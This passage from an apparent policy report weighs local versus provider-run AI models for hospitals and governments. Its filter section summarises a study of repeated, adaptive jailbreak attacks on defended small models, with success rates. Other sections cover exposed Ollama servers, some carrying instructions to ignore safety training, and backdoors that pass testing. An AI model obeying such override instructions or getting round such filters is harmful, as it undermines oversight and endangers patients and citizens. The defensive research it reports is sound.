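Test results apply only to the version and configuration of a model that was tested. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter on its own servers, and warned that the model might behave differently through Z.ai's network service, especially in tests of security and safeguards. If a hospital compresses the model to half a byte per parameter, CAISI's results no longer apply to the model it is running. This format is very common on small servers, and a model can keep its exam scores in it while its refusals change.

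The Swiss developers published copies of Apertus from several stages of training, so Otroshi Shahreza could see when the leak grew. In the smaller model, the request for a correction worked 71% of the time after the first stage, 82% after the second, which rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, and 97% after the third, which trained the model on preferred answers. In the larger model, the third stage cut leaks in response to plain requests from 32% to 4%, but asking for a correction still worked about 95% of the time. A ministry that tested only plain requests would have thought the new version was much better at protecting privacy.

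Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the weights. Many models have a setting that makes them write out their reasoning before they answer. When Otroshi Shahreza turned it on, the smaller Apertus model exposed protected data in 87% of its replies, counting the reasoning, compared with 69% with the setting off. Qwen3 32B revealed less in its answers to plain requests, but it refused to say whether someone had a mental illness for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't, so anyone who noticed the pattern could treat a refusal as evidence of a mental illness.

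Average scores can hide such differences. The Polish developers trained two copies of a 12-billion-parameter model on the same examples, grouped differently. The copies had similar average scores, but one was noticeably worse at writing. A hospital that wants a model to write letters would have to check the writing scores separately.

Mistakes in the setup can also look like faults in the model. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The Swiss developers released their larger model without a final round of training, meant to align it with a charter of values, because its mathematics scores had fallen. They later traced the drop to mismatched settings in the software that splits text into pieces for the model. A hospital's IT department can misread a test in the same way, so it should try to reproduce one of the maker's published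 scores, as CAISI did, before it trusts its own results.

### Filters against an attacker who tries again

When tests show that a local model answers too many harmful requests, the simplest remedy is to add safeguards around it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measured how well safeguards that need no training work for two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both were stored at half a byte per parameter, as a small institution might well run them.

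They compared three defences. The first is a reminder, placed after the user's message, to decline harmful requests. The second, marking, puts the message between special signs and tells the model to treat it as text to work on, not as instructions. The third, a layered defence, combines both and then has the same model reread its answer without seeing the conversation. If the answer looks harmful, the model replaces it with a refusal.

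The researchers first tested each defence on 300 fixed harmful requests. They then had another AI model attack it, making up to ten attempts at each goal and rewriting its prompt after every failure. False refusals are the share of 250 harmless requests that the model declined. All figures are percentages.

| Model and defence | Attacks succeeding, fixed requests | Attacks succeeding, up to ten attempts | False refusals |
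|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 34.0 | 74.3 | 9.6 |
| Qwen, reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen, marking | 20.3 | 56.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen, layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama, none | 21.7 | 47.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama, reminder | 8.0 | 16.3 | 22.8 |
| Llama, marking | 7.0 | 31.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama, layered | 4.0 | 11.7 | 25.6 |

With Qwen, fewer than one in ten attacks using the fixed requests got past the layered defence, and given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 6.8% and 13.5%. But an attacker with ten attempts succeeded at 45% of the goals. A supplier that advertises the first figure is therefore reporting the risk only from attackers who stop after one attempt.

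Relying on fixed tests can also lead to choosing the wrong product. On Llama, the reminder and the marking seem equally good against fixed requests, but the persistent attacker got past the marking almost twice as often as it got past the reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can more easily persuade a model to stop treating a message as mere text than to abandon a plain safety duty.

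Most of the attacker's gain on Qwen came from trying again. An attacker who could read the model's replies beat the layered defence on 48 of 100 sampled goals, and one who learned only that each attempt had failed beat it on 41. Vaguer refusals would therefore help little. A limit on repeated attempts might help more, though the study didn't test one. A hospital can limit attempts by employees who log in, but an attacker on a public website can return under another name.

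The check on the answer provided most of the benefit. On fixed requests to Qwen, the two protections on the input left a success rate of 18.3%, and adding the check lowered it to 9.7%. The check caused only 16 of the 49 wrongful refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. An institution could try the check by itself first, which might keep much of the protection with fewer wrongful refusals, but Bayoumi and colleagues did not test the check alone.

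The first design used a classifier to pick out risky requests and protected the model only against those, so that ordinary users would not suffer. It had to be abandoned because the classifier let 116 of the 300 harmful requests through as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

Stronger protection brought disproportionately more false refusals. On Qwen, each additional percentage point of false refusals lowered the persistent attacker's success rate by 11.7 points with the reminder, 6.3 with marking and 2.9 with the layered defence. Moving from marking to the layered defence lowered it by only about 1.6 points for each further point of false refusals. On Llama, the reduction per point of false refusals started lower and fell less, from 2.9 points with marking to about 2 with the reminder or the layered defence.

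The harmless requests in this test deliberately resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals. Police analysts and toxicologists might not, because much of their normal work sounds alarming. A hospital would gain very little from this defence in an internal tool that summarises records, where nobody is trying to misuse the model, and it might lose useful answers. The extra refusals are easier to justify in a public chatbot, where misuse is more likely.

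Other local filters might do better than the one in these tests, which used the same small model to write the answer and to check it. The filter could catch only what that model recognised as harmful, so a separate, larger checker might catch more. Anthropic trains classifiers for this purpose. SC Media reports that Anthropic's automated attacks on Fable 5's hacking safeguards, which ran for up to 400 turns, succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the older Opus 4.8. The attacks were different from those on Qwen and Llama, so the figures can't be compared with theirs, but they do show how much a company can gain by investing in its filters.

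Hospitals can test their own models on affordable hardware. The eight full runs with the persistent attacker took about 165 hours on a single consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, plus a laptop for judging the answers. A small IT department could run such a test for a week before opening a chatbot to the public.

### Monitoring a model in use

Some faults appear only after release, and a provider with many customers will usually see them first. Suppose a model makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 10,000 documents. A hospital that produces 10,000 documents a year would see it about once a year, and might take it for a clerk's error. A provider that handles a million such documents a day would see it about 100 times a day.

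Attacks are also harder to spot from within one hospital. If someone sends one malicious email to each of 300 hospitals that run their own models, each hospital sees a single odd message. A provider that serves all of them could recognise the campaign if it kept the traffic long enough and looked for the pattern. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule exists for this purpose. The company also invites outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and said in June that it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Few hospitals could staff a similar team.

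However, the provider mostly looks for what it considers misuse. If a letter drafted by the model omits an allergy, nothing in the conversation looks suspicious, and the provider doesn't have the rest of the patient's file. The hospital does, so it can compare a sample of letters with the full records. It can also count how often doctors correct the model's drafts and see which department corrects them most. It can do much of this with a provider-run model too, if it keeps its own copies of the requests and answers.

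With a local model, the hospital can do this monitoring without an outside company holding the text. But the logs would be among the hospital's most sensitive records, particularly if they include the model's reasoning. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, models that withheld a person's data in the answer sometimes wrote it out in the reasoning. This happened in 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, and an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference. So a technician who reads the logs to find a software fault could see diagnoses that the model had correctly kept from the user. The hospital should restrict who can open the logs and delete them on a schedule, as it would expect a provider to do.

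Institutions can recover part of a provider's wider view of faults by sharing the ones they find. The developers of the first Apertus release set up a public place to report bad answers (*Apertus*, 2025). A hospital can't post a real patient's letter there, so someone first has to reproduce the fault with invented data. This takes time, and a busy department may fix its own problem without reporting it. A health ministry could make reporting easier with a confidential exchange for its hospitals, run by people who are allowed to see patient data.

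### Repairs

Anthropic took a little over two weeks to build the classifier that blocks Amazon's jailbreak, and every Fable 5 customer then had it without installing anything. A provider can do this because it controls every copy of the model its customers use.

Providers decide which faults to repair first, and their priorities may differ from a hospital's. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Anthropic promises to start on temporary protections immediately for jailbreaks at the most severe level. But the scale doesn't cover methods that make Claude reveal its instructions, and the company doesn't intend to prevent them. A hospital that puts several patients' records in those instructions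 therefore can't expect the provider's hacking filters to protect those records.

A local repair has more steps. Somebody at the hospital has to learn of the fault, and the maker or an outside specialist has to produce a corrected version. The hospital then has to check the files, compress them to fit its server, repeat any fine-tuning, run its tests and get approval from whoever oversees clinical software. If each step takes only a few days, the old version stays in use for a month. The maker may also move on to a new model and never correct the old one.

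In the meantime, the hospital can repair the system around the model. To address the Apertus leak, it can change which records the software loads, which would probably take a day or two, whereas a new version of the model could take months. It can also withdraw an agent's permission to send email, or replace a public chatbot that gives dangerous advice with a telephone number. A hospital can take the same quick measures with a provider-run model, but it depends on them more with a local one, so it should decide beforehand who may order them at night or at a weekend.

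### The advantage of a model that stays the same

One benefit of the slow cycle is that a thorough round of tests remains valid for as long as the hospital keeps the same version, settings and kind of work. A hospital that spends 150 hours of doctors' time on 3,000 cases can rely on the results for years, whereas a provider's update could suddenly invalidate part of that work.

Such updates can make a model worse for a particular customer. Fable 5 was far stronger than its predecessors in most respects, but a crisis service that moved to it automatically would also have received its poorer responses about suicide. A service running a local model could have compared both versions and kept the old one.

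A fixed version also lets an institution investigate a decision long afterwards. Suppose a ministry uses a model to summarise benefit claims, and a claimant appeals in 2028 against a decision made in 2026. If the ministry has kept the weights, software, settings, instructions and documents, it can run the summary again, then change one detail, such as the claimant's nationality, and see whether the summary changes. Otroshi Shahreza used a similar technique, with pairs of records that differed in a single field, to distinguish real leaks from lucky guesses. If a provider ran the model instead, it might have retired that version by 2028, leaving the ministry with only the old summary to examine.

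To make such a comparison, the ministry has to turn off the randomness models usually use to choose words. Outputs can still differ slightly on different hardware, so the ministry should rerun a few old cases whenever it replaces a server.

But a fixed model also gives attackers a fixed target. Bayoumi and colleagues collected 664 attacks that had beaten one of their defended models. Of the attacks that had worked on a defended Qwen, only 7% succeeded against Llama with the same defence. Attacks this specific to one model remain useful for as long as an institution keeps that model, and become much less useful when it changes. A court can safely keep an old model version for years in an internal summariser that outsiders never write to, but not in a public chatbot.

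### Exposed servers

An institution that runs its own model can accidentally leave its server open to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, scanned the internet for servers running Ollama, a popular free program for local models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but many owners had changed this. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 servers in 130 countries that anyone on the internet could reach.

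That total overstates how many are open at once, because 36% of the servers appeared only once. A lasting core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. In a separate count, Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600. Many of the servers were on home or telephone-company networks and probably belonged to hobbyists. The researchers often couldn't tell who owned a server, so the figures don't show how many hospitals or ministries made this mistake.

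The consequences depend on what the owner connected to the model. If nothing is connected, a stranger can still use it to write spam or phishing emails at the owner's expense. If the model can search internal documents, the stranger can ask it to summarise them. Nearly half of the servers advertised that their models could use tools, which may include running programs or calling other systems. SentinelLABS considers servers with tool use and no login the most dangerous. At least 201 servers had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training.

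A model server that anyone on the internet can reach would undo a hospital's main reason for running the model locally. The hospital would have kept its records from an American company with a contract and a security department, but exposed them to everyone else. Preventing this takes ordinary IT work: a login for every user, no direct connection from the internet, and regular outside scans for servers that employees have set up without asking. A hospital that already secures its patient database can do this, but a small clinic without IT staff may be safer using a provider's hosted model.

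The software that runs the model also needs updates. SentinelLABS found that 48% of the servers had one particular 4-bit format, and that the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families were the most common everywhere. It warns that a flaw in how a common model or format handles text could affect a large share of the servers at once. Institutions that freeze a model for testing therefore still have to install security updates to the server software promptly, then run a short set of tests to check that the model still gives the same answers.

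Updates and passwords do not help against a backdoor in the weights. A model with one will pass 300 tests, or 30,000, as long as none contains the trigger, because the 3/n limit applies only to the kind of text the hospital tested. The hospital's best protection is to give the model the same narrow permissions that limit the damage from a hijacked agent. A provider-run model could contain a backdoor too. Its customers can't examine the weights, but the provider can, and it can also withdraw the model from everyone as soon as someone discovers the trigger.

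## What governments and hospitals have bought, and what happened

Whether anyone tests, monitors and repairs a local model often depends on what the institution asked for when it bought it. Governments have published a fair amount about where their AI systems keep data, but much less about how the models must behave. France has released some of the most detailed records, including an evaluation of a trial with 10,000 licences.

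### One assistant for a million French employees

On 16 June 2026 the French government opened an AI assistant to about a million state employees, according to Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026). Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu justified the project by saying that France should not depend on tools developed by foreign powers and that the state's data needed protection. The announcement came days after the suspension of Anthropic's models, but the project began before the suspension.

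The finance ministry had signed an agreement for the trial in November 2025. That agreement, the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), required the state's IT directorate, DINUM, to provide a chatbot that used Mistral Medium 3 or a later version. The French cloud company Outscale would host it on dedicated infrastructure that met SecNumCloud, a French government cloud security standard. The system is therefore domestic, but not local to the ministries that use it.

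The agreement capped the finance ministry's contribution at €129,849. DINUM was to record what employees used the assistant for, so that the results could guide purchases from mid-2026. The agreement included no tests for invented facts, harmful answers or resistance to hidden instructions. A separate project agreement contains "essential requirements" that may go further. SecNumCloud covers only the hosting.

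It is less clear how the nationwide version is hosted. In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament complained that the government had not disclosed this and that Mistral's main investors were not European. Foreign investors matter less if the state can keep the model. DINUM's *Modèles disponibles*, a list of models that public bodies can use, includes the 128-billion-parameter Mistral Medium 3.5 and links to its weights on Hugging Face, so the state could probably keep running that version even if Mistral changed owners or closed its service.

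#### What the trial measured

The trial ran from December 2025 to June 2026 in six ministries, including justice, finance and education. *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), an evaluation by DITP, the state's public transformation directorate, combined surveys and interviews with a small experiment. About 30 volunteers replied to a chain of emails and summarised a six-page document. One group used the assistant only for the summary and the other only for the emails. Two people then marked the work out of 20.

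| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Mark without AI | Mark with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to emails | 21 min | 19 min | 14.14 | 15.09 |
| Summarising a document | 33 min | 28 min | 14.15 | 15.43 |

The groups swapped tasks, so if one group had simply been faster, the assistant would have seemed to help with one task and hurt with the other. It seemed to help with both. Still, 30 volunteers are too few for firm conclusions, and DITP warns against applying the results to the whole civil service. The experiment also didn't include a frontier model, so it can't show how much better the employees might have done with one.

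In the surveys, 75% of testers in the finance and justice ministries called the assistant useful for their job. 66% of respondents felt that it saved time, and roughly half of those estimated that it saved them several hours a week. Savings that large are hard to reconcile with the assistant's recorded use. DINUM's *L'Assistant* reports just over half a million messages from 10,000 users in six months, or about two per user per week. The most enthusiastic users may have been the most likely to answer the surveys. In the finance ministries, responses fell from 1,359 at the start to 465 at the end.

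Some of the saved time also went into checking. One manager told the evaluators that the tool saved managers no time because they had to check everything. Testers' main reason for not using it more was a lack of trust in its answers, and 76% of those in the final survey named possible errors as a risk. The evaluation does not report how many errors the assistant made or how many of them readers missed, which a hospital or tax office would most need to know before relying on it.

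#### Did it stop staff from using other chatbots?

The government also wanted to reduce shadow AI, the use of unapproved AI tools. Up to 40% of French public employees might use such tools, according to a report for three government inspectorates by Letier, Mercier and colleagues (2026). In an April survey, DITP's *Perception des agents publics sur l’arrivée de l’IA au travail* (2026), the figure was 55%. But 89% of respondents already used AI at work, so the survey probably attracted people interested in AI.

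Of the testers, 56% said the assistant had led them to use foreign tools such as ChatGPT less often at work, although 57% thought other chatbots met their needs better. An official tool can therefore draw staff away from public chatbots even if it isn't as good. But those testers may still use foreign tools every week, and nobody checked their answers against records of which websites employees visited.

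Critics focused on the quality gap. Carbon (2026) argues in an opinion article, *L’État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents*, that the state chose a tool poorly suited to its employees. Imperatrice (2026), covering the June launch for Numerama in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, reported that the state was forbidding tools like ChatGPT and imposing a French model. DINUM's guide for state employees, *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026), has no regulatory force of its own, so individual ministries still have to make and enforce rules.

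Although the tool was meant to protect data, some testers in the trial also said they used it less because they could not enter sensitive data. If a magistrate may not paste a case file into the official assistant, the state gets the weaker model without much of the confidentiality it was paying for, and the magistrate may be tempted to paste the file somewhere else.

The cost of these projects is hard to judge. The inspectorates' report (IGAS, 2026, English version) puts AI commitments from 2023 to 2025 at €8.7 million for DINUM, €26.2 million for ministries and €18.7 million for the national employment agency. It also says the state's method for evaluating digital projects leaves out indirect costs and what happens over a system's lifetime. For a model the state hosts, those costs include retesting, security updates and staff who watch for faults, so the method could make such a project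 look cheaper than it is.

### The Treasury's Chinese model

The French finance ministry's Treasury directorate, which advises the government on economic policy and trade, tried an internal assistant called HéphAIstos that it had built on Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba. Most of the French state was waiting for a Mistral assistant at the time. Clubic's *IA chinoise : Bercy stoppe un test après des réponses jugées biaisées* (2026) reports that nearly 100 of the directorate's 1,300 employees had used HéphAIstos since early June, including on confidential data. The project also included a tool for transcribing speech in several languages.

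Users soon complained that answers about China were slanted. A senior official told Le Monde that the choice of model was extremely serious for the advice the government received on trade with China, according to L'Informaticien's *Bercy débranche Qwen AI après des soupçons de biais prochinois*. The ministry stopped the test on 23 June, citing biases in some answers about China, and switched to a Mistral model the next day.

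The ministry does not seem to have published the answers that caused the complaints or any safety requirements for the test. There is also no public evidence that a slanted answer reached a minister. The small trial served its purpose by limiting the fault to about 100 people instead of 1,300. But users found the fault by accident, because they happened to know about China. Testers could probably have found it in an afternoon by asking the model twenty questions about Chinese trade and politics.

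The quick switch shows an advantage of building a tool whose model can be replaced. A directorate that had fine-tuned Qwen on its own notes, or spent months validating it, would have lost that work by changing models overnight.

### Slanted answers

A slanted answer favours one side's account of a disputed or politically sensitive subject because of the model's training. It may state something false, leave out facts that embarrass that side, or refuse to discuss the subject. Institutions should count it as faulty work, as they would a discharge letter that omits an allergy.

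Running a model locally does not remove its political slant, which is in the weights. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* cites a study in which researchers ran DeepSeek's R1 locally and found censorship in the model itself as well as in the company's app.

In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it evaluated. CAISI later found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so a ministry that tested the model only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

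#### On the French state's own platform

In October 2026 the journalist Tristan Mendès France tested two Chinese models that DINUM was offering to public bodies through Albert API, a service that lets them connect their own software to a model. *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2* (Mendès France, 2026) reports 5,209 answers from the two models and more than 70 public projects using the service.

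He asked both models 20 questions in French, 20 times each, to test for Chinese propaganda. DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated Beijing's position or refused to answer 86% of the time, and was correct only 4% of the time. In 166 of its 400 answers, it stated a falsehood or repeated propaganda. When asked whether China had invaded Tibet in 1950, it answered "Non" all 20 times. Qwen3-Coder refused to answer only 13 out of 400 times. When it went wrong, it usually stated something false, which is harder for a reader to notice than a refusal.

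DINUM had warned in its model list that DeepSeek may censor some answers, and it recommended the model only for writing code. It described the trial as a way to find out whether that limitation was acceptable. But it gave no such warning about Qwen3-Coder, and restricting a model to code only partly solves the problem. Mendès France gave both models 17 programming tasks that touched on sensitive subjects, such as building a web page component to display detention camps in Xinjiang. DeepSeek refused or repeated Beijing's line in 58% of its answers, compared with 29% for Qwen3-Coder.

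Few public-sector programmers will be asked to build that component. The questions were meant to provoke slanted answers, so 86% is closer to a worst case than to a rate for office work. If an office asked its model 10,000 questions a year and 200 were as sensitive as these, about 172 answers would be slanted or missing at the measured rate. A hospital that asked two such questions would get about two slanted or missing answers. The Treasury directorate had good reason to stop its trial, but a hospital could use the same model for discharge letters and almost never encounter the fault.

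Some effects on ordinary work may be less obvious. CrowdStrike, a security company, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code 27% of the time when a programming request mentioned Tibet, and 19% of the time when it didn't. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) cites this result. Code written for a refugee agency could therefore be worse than code written for a water company for the same task, and a programmer reading it would see nothing political in it.

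#### European models have it too

Replacing Qwen with a European model helps but does not fully solve the problem. In the same article, Mendès France reports that Mistral Medium denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but in none of ten in French and English. This could affect a Treasury official who works from Chinese documents and questions the model in Chinese. It isn't public which Mistral model replaced Qwen in HéphAIstos, or whether the directorate tested it in Chinese.

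Portugal's state model, Amália, shows how training data can introduce a slant. Its developers used DeepSeek to generate part of its safety-training data and an Alibaba tool to sort that data. On questions about Xinjiang, the Uyghurs, Mao and the shootings of June 1989, Amália answered "no" 26 times out of 36. EuroLLM, the European model it is based on, never did. The DeepSeek data are the most likely explanation for this large difference, although the percentages are rough with so few questions and other parts of the training could have contributed.

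Models made outside China can also have a political slant. Trabucchi's *European AI and the propaganda test* describes a study by the Institute of the Estonian Language that ranked 60 AI systems by how well they resisted Kremlin propaganda. Mistral's model came 47th, behind Chinese models. The Estonian government funds the institute and has an obvious interest in the subject, but that gives the institute little reason to favour Chinese models over French ones.

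A model's slant seems difficult to remove by further training. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to do so. The Swiss company Infomaniak, whose assistant partly uses Qwen, told Mendès France that it adds instructions and filters, and checks answers against other sources. His few tests of the assistant produced correct answers. An office with a small technical team could similarly give the model reliable documents to work from, or use another model for the affected subjects.

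Users, rather than buyers' tests, also exposed a case in the United States. In September 2026, people online pointed out that a search tool run by the Federal Register, the government's official journal, used Qwen. The Federal Register withdrew the tool the same day.

### Security work after a data breach

Hackers broke into the French tax authority's database and exposed personal details of taxpayers and businesses, a more pressing problem for the authority than slanted answers. A later investigation blamed weak access controls, according to *Hack of French tax data base possible because of weak systems* (McCulloch, 2026). Several other government databases were attacked over the summer.

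The French tax authority will use Mistral's AI to strengthen its cybersecurity, look for possible tax fraud and check discrepancies in returns, according to *France’s tax office turns to AI after major hack* (McCulloch, 2026). The hosting terms, the number of users and any safety requirements do not appear to be public, and it is too early for results.

Security review is one of the hardest cases for a buyer. The best frontier models are much better at it, so a weaker model may miss a flaw that an attacker with a better one will find. But a government would be very reluctant to send abroad a list of the flaws in its tax system. The authority could reduce this conflict by giving a frontier model only the program code, with no taxpayer data, though the code itself might show an attacker where to look. Neither kind of model would have made up for weak limits on who could open the database and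 from where, and tightening those limits does not require AI.

The French armed forces made a similar choice on a larger scale. Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026) describes a three-year contract that gives them and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and document tools. Some of the systems are on the forces' own premises. The defence ministry's AI agency leads the work, which is supposed to speed up staff work and decisions. The safety requirements and test results do not appear to be public. An army has legitimate reasons to keep them secret, but other institutions can't learn from them as a result.

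### Ukraine's preference for models it can run

Ukraine has the clearest stated reason for local deployment because it is at war, and its government services and armed forces cannot risk losing a system they depend on. In July 2026 Roman Kyslyi, chief AI officer at the Ministry of Digital Transformation, told Reuters that the country would favour models it could run on its own servers. Marchandon and Lo Nostro (2026) report in *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says* that the June suspension had reinforced this policy.

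The policy depends on who controls the model, not on the supplier's nationality. Kyslyi called the model "essentially a commodity" and said there were no restrictions if a supplier would let Ukraine run its model locally. That makes sense as protection against a cut-off, but less as protection against slanted answers. CEPA, an American think tank, describes an audit in which DeepSeek's answers about the war were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its answers in Russian supported Kremlin talking points. Many Ukrainians speak Russian, so a public service built on such a model could give them a different account of the war than it gives Ukrainian speakers.

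Ukraine has chosen an American model, Google's open-weight Gemma, as the base for a national model it is developing with the telephone company Kyivstar. Government services, private companies and the military are meant to use it. The ministry also compared Mistral's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to Kyslyi, Gemma and Mistral matched remote-only models on many performance tests, but Reuters gives no scores and does not mention safety tests.

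Kyivstar and the ministry planned to release the model in autumn 2026. By early December, there was no clear public evidence that they had released it, or that anyone had independently tested how well it refuses harmful requests and resists hidden instructions. Gemma's test results cannot replace such tests, because further training in Ukrainian could have changed both behaviors. A single model used for benefit claims and military staff work would also need separate tests for each use, since refusals that protect citizens could hinder military staff.

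#### Gemini in the meantime

The assistant in Diia, Ukraine's app for government services, currently uses Google's Gemini. Google runs the model and provides access for free through servers in the European Union. Because Ukraine doesn't control the model, it removes personal data from each query before sending it. Kyslyi described the arrangement as temporary.

Removing personal data works well for a question such as how to replace a lost passport, because Gemini can explain the procedure without the person's name or passport number. It works less well for a soldier's description of an injury, where the place, date and rank may identify the soldier even without a name. If the software removes those too, the answer may become useless. A hospital would have the same difficulty with discharge letters, which consist mostly of such details.

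This protects citizens' data, but if Google or the American government cut Ukraine off, Diia would lose its assistant until the ministry connected another model. Having a local model ready would make the switch much easier, even if its answers were slightly worse. Customers of a free service also have little bargaining power over later prices or terms.

### Keeping a provider's data in the country

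Britain's Ministry of Justice, by contrast, agreed in October 2025 to give about 2,500 employees ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's service for organisations. At the same time, OpenAI began offering business customers in Britain the option of storing their data in the country. The ministry got a frontier model without having to buy or secure its own servers.

Storing the data in Britain does not protect the ministry from a suspension like the one in June, since an American company still operates the model. The arrangement is attractive if losing the service for a few weeks would only be an inconvenience, but less suitable for a court that could not hold hearings without it. Neither detailed safety requirements nor error measurements seem to be public, so readers can't tell from Britain's experience whether the stronger model led to better work than France's.

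### Hospitals

Hospitals adopted local models fastest in China. In the spring of 2025, Dian Zeng and colleagues wrote in the medical journal JAMA that more than 300 Chinese hospitals had begun using DeepSeek's models since January, including for diagnosis and treatment decisions. The models were cheap, and hospitals could run them on their own servers, so patient records did not have to leave the building.

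Zeng and colleagues thought this was happening too quickly. The models could give plausible but wrong answers. Doctors might trust them too much, while more careful doctors would have to spend time checking answers when a patient needed quick treatment. Running the models locally also made each hospital responsible for security, and many lacked the staff and systems for it. Regulators shared some of these concerns, and Hunan province had already prohibited using AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

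The dates support the warning about speed. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and CAISI published its results on R1's weaknesses at the end of September. A hospital that installed the model in February had used it for more than seven months before those results came out. Hospitals may have run their own tests, but there is no public national record of what those tests found or of how many patients the models helped or harmed, and the number of hospitals that bought a tool is not evidence that it was safe.

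The university hospital in Freiburg, Germany, published more useful evidence, though from an experiment rather than daily use. In 2024 Felix Heilmeyer and colleagues trained four models with 7 billion parameters to write German medical reports on the hospital's own limited hardware. Two people judged 102 reports from the best model, and both considered 95 of them (93.1%) usable as they were or with minor changes. That model was built for German, which again suggests that a small hospital should choose by language and not only by general rankings.

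Even so, 7 of the 102 reports did not satisfy both raters. At that rate, a hospital that produced 10,000 reports a year would have to rewrite nearly 700. The measure also reflects how much editing a report needs, not how much harm an error could do. Adding a missing allergy is a minor edit, but leaving it out is serious. The study didn't measure how many such errors a busy doctor would miss, and its raters didn't judge any reports by a frontier model for comparison.

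A 2025 study by Robert Korom and colleagues came closer to measuring harm. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to warn clinicians about possible mistakes, and the researchers compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The share of patients who later reported feeling no better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

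OpenAI helped carry out the study, which used a model run by its provider, so the results are not direct evidence about local deployment. But the study shows that a clinic can measure whether a model reduces errors. A hospital with a local model could do the same by giving half its doctors the tool first and the rest a few months later.

### What buyers could ask for

The French, Ukrainian and British purchases all came with conditions on where data went or who controlled the servers. Public conditions on how the model behaves are much rarer. DINUM's *Pacte Numérique et IA*, a September 2026 agreement between the French state and its software industry, aims to speed up the use of sovereign products. DINUM (2026) had earlier announced the goal of reducing the state's dependence on suppliers outside Europe. A supplier can meet both goals with an inaccurate model, such as one that invents tax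 rules.

The cases suggest several requirements that would cost little to add to a contract:

- The supplier tells the buyer which other models it used to build the product or generate its training data. Portugal's experience with Amália shows why a European name is not enough.
- The buyer tests the exact model it will use, in every language its staff work in, before it gives the model confidential data. The tests include subjects on which the model's maker, or the maker's government, has an interest.
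- The buyer may keep and run the weights if the supplier changes its terms, goes bankrupt or stops the service.
- The supplier reports known faults and gives notice before it changes the model, and the buyer can postpone the change while it runs its own tests.

Small institutions have little power to demand such terms alone. A health ministry could negotiate them for all its hospitals and publish the test results, so that each hospital would not have to discover the same faults itself.

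### What the cases can and cannot settle

None of these buyers published a comparison of the errors a local model and a frontier model made on the same work. The table shows what they or others measured.

| Case | Published evidence | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| French assistant | Time, marks and users' opinions | The same tasks without AI |
| HéphAIstos | Users' complaints | Nothing |
| Ukraine's choice of Gemma | An official's summary of performance tests | Other models, without published scores |
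| Chinese hospitals | Number of hospitals using DeepSeek | Nothing |
| Freiburg | Ratings of 102 reports | No frontier model in the human ratings |
| Nairobi clinics | Clinical errors | Clinicians without the tool |

The publicly known failures are probably not typical. Slanted answers may be overrepresented because they can be easier to notice than ordinary mistakes. An official who reads that there are no camps in Xinjiang can recognise the error and send a screenshot to a journalist, while a doctor may never learn that a summary left out an allergy. Institutions also have reasons to keep quiet about mistakes, such as lawsuits, embarrassment and the privacy of the people affected.

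For the same reason, the lack of a known disaster in Chinese hospitals is only weak evidence that their models are safe. It would be stronger evidence if the hospitals had systematically looked for harm and published what they found. The end of HéphAIstos also doesn't show that local models are a mistake. If Alibaba had run the model for the Treasury directorate, the directorate would have had the same slanted answers, and Alibaba would have received its confidential data.

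France could fill much of the gap cheaply because DITP already has tasks, markers and volunteers. It could repeat its experiment with a third group that used a frontier model, using invented documents instead of real ones so that no confidential data left the country. If the markers also counted serious errors and how many the volunteers noticed, a ministry would know what it was giving up by choosing the domestic model for that kind of work.

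## Comparing the risks for a particular use

Until a buyer publishes such a comparison, an institution has to make its own estimate. It can do this for one use at a time by adding up the expected losses from each kind of failure:

expected yearly loss = Σ (n × p × c)

For each kind of failure, n is the number of times a year it could happen, p is the chance that it happens each time, and c is its average cost. A hospital would calculate the total once for a local model and once for a provider-run one. It would then add the cost of buying and running each option, which the formula leaves out.

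### One hospital, two uses

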